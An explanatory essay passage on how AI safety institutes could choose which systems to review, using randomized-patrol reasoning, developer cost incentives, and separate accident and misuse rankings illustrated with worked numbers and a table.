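Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. An attack would do 6 units of damage at the larger terminal and 3 at the smaller, but none where the patrol happens to be. If the patrol always guards the larger terminal, the attacker goes to the smaller one and does 3 units of damage. If it instead guards the larger terminal on a random two-thirds of days and the smaller on the rest, an attack on either does an expected 2 units:

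(1/3) × 6 = (2/3) × 3 = 2

The same patrol has cut the expected damage by a third. The attacker can study it for months and learn the exact proportions but still can't predict where it will be tomorrow. The police could even publish the proportions, as long as they kept each day's draw secret.

This result holds only if the attacker must act before learning where the patrol is. If the attacker can see the patrol first, the random plan allows 3 units of damage on two-thirds of days and 6 on the others, an average of 4, which is worse than always guarding the larger terminal.

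A pre-deployment review is closer to this second case, because reviewers finish before launch and attackers choose a system afterwards. Someone who fails to misuse one chatbot can usually try another the same evening, so attackers can find weakly protected systems without knowing which ones were reviewed. Choosing systems for review at random may therefore do little to deter them, and it can leave the most dangerous system unexamined. The airport method is better suited to monitoring after release, when a company can vary which accounts its staff investigate and catch misuse as it happens.

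Another difference is that developers, not attackers, submit systems for review. Most developers don't want criminals to use their products, but they may want to save money on testing, and unpredictable selection can discourage this. Suppose a company could save $200,000 by skipping its own safety tests, but would lose $3 million in delays and lost customers if a review exposed this. Skipping the tests is profitable if the chance of such a review is below about 6.7%. Under a fixed ranking, a product known to be fortieth in line has no chance of a review. A lottery that gave it an 8% chance would make the tests worth doing and also show reviewers what their score misses.

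The lottery is much weaker without serious consequences for failing. If a bad review cost the company only $500,000, the chance of being reviewed would have to be 40%, which no institute could offer to every product. AISI and CAISI can't impose penalties, and a developer in a voluntary scheme can decline to take part. Reviewers also can't inspect an unreleased model entirely by surprise, because the developer has to hand it over. They can still vary their tests and buy ordinary access to the released product to check that it behaves like the version they reviewed.

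### Separate rankings for accidents and misuse

A feature can greatly increase the risk of accidents but barely increase the risk of misuse, so a single score for both has to be a compromise. Suppose reviewers score four systems from 0 to 5 on each kind of risk and have time to review two.

| System | Accident score | Misuse score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
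| Open-weight model | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Public chatbot | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Office network agent | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If reviewers use the average, they will review the chatbot and the network agent. The hospital assistant, which is the most likely to cause a serious accident, comes last, and the open-weight model, which is the most open to serious misuse, comes third. With separate rankings for accidents and misuse, they would review those two systems instead.

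The right choice depends on how much harm each point represents. If each additional point means ten times as much harm, the hospital assistant and the open-weight model would each do about nine times as much total harm as either the chatbot or the network agent, so the average reverses the correct order. If each point adds the same amount of harm, the chatbot and the network agent are indeed the riskiest overall. It therefore makes sense to show the total alongside the two rankings, so that reviewers notice a system that is fairly risky in both ways.

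Reviewers who estimate harm in dollars can add harm from misuse to harm from accidents, but they first have to subtract the damage that attackers would still do with another system. Suppose criminals would do $50 million of damage with a closed model, which would also cause $2 million in accidents. A hospital assistant would cause $10 million in accidents and no misuse. The closed model's total is about five times as large. But if the criminals could switch to an open model and still do $45 million of damage, a perfect review of the closed model would avert only $7 million in harm, compared with $10 million for the hospital assistant.

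The misuse ranking also needs updating more often than the accident ranking. The release of a strong open-weight model immediately lowers the value of protecting every closed model of similar ability, even if those models haven't changed, because attackers can use the open one instead. The accident ranking usually needs updating only when a developer changes a system or its users.

Separate rankings also make it easier to assign reviewers, because different risks require different expertise. Doctors and statisticians can measure how often a hospital assistant gets a dose wrong, while security experts are better at trying to make a model attack a company network. A manager who sees only a combined score of 3.5 doesn't know which team to send. With two lists, each team can start at the top of its own, and the manager can move money to whichever team's next review would avert more harm.
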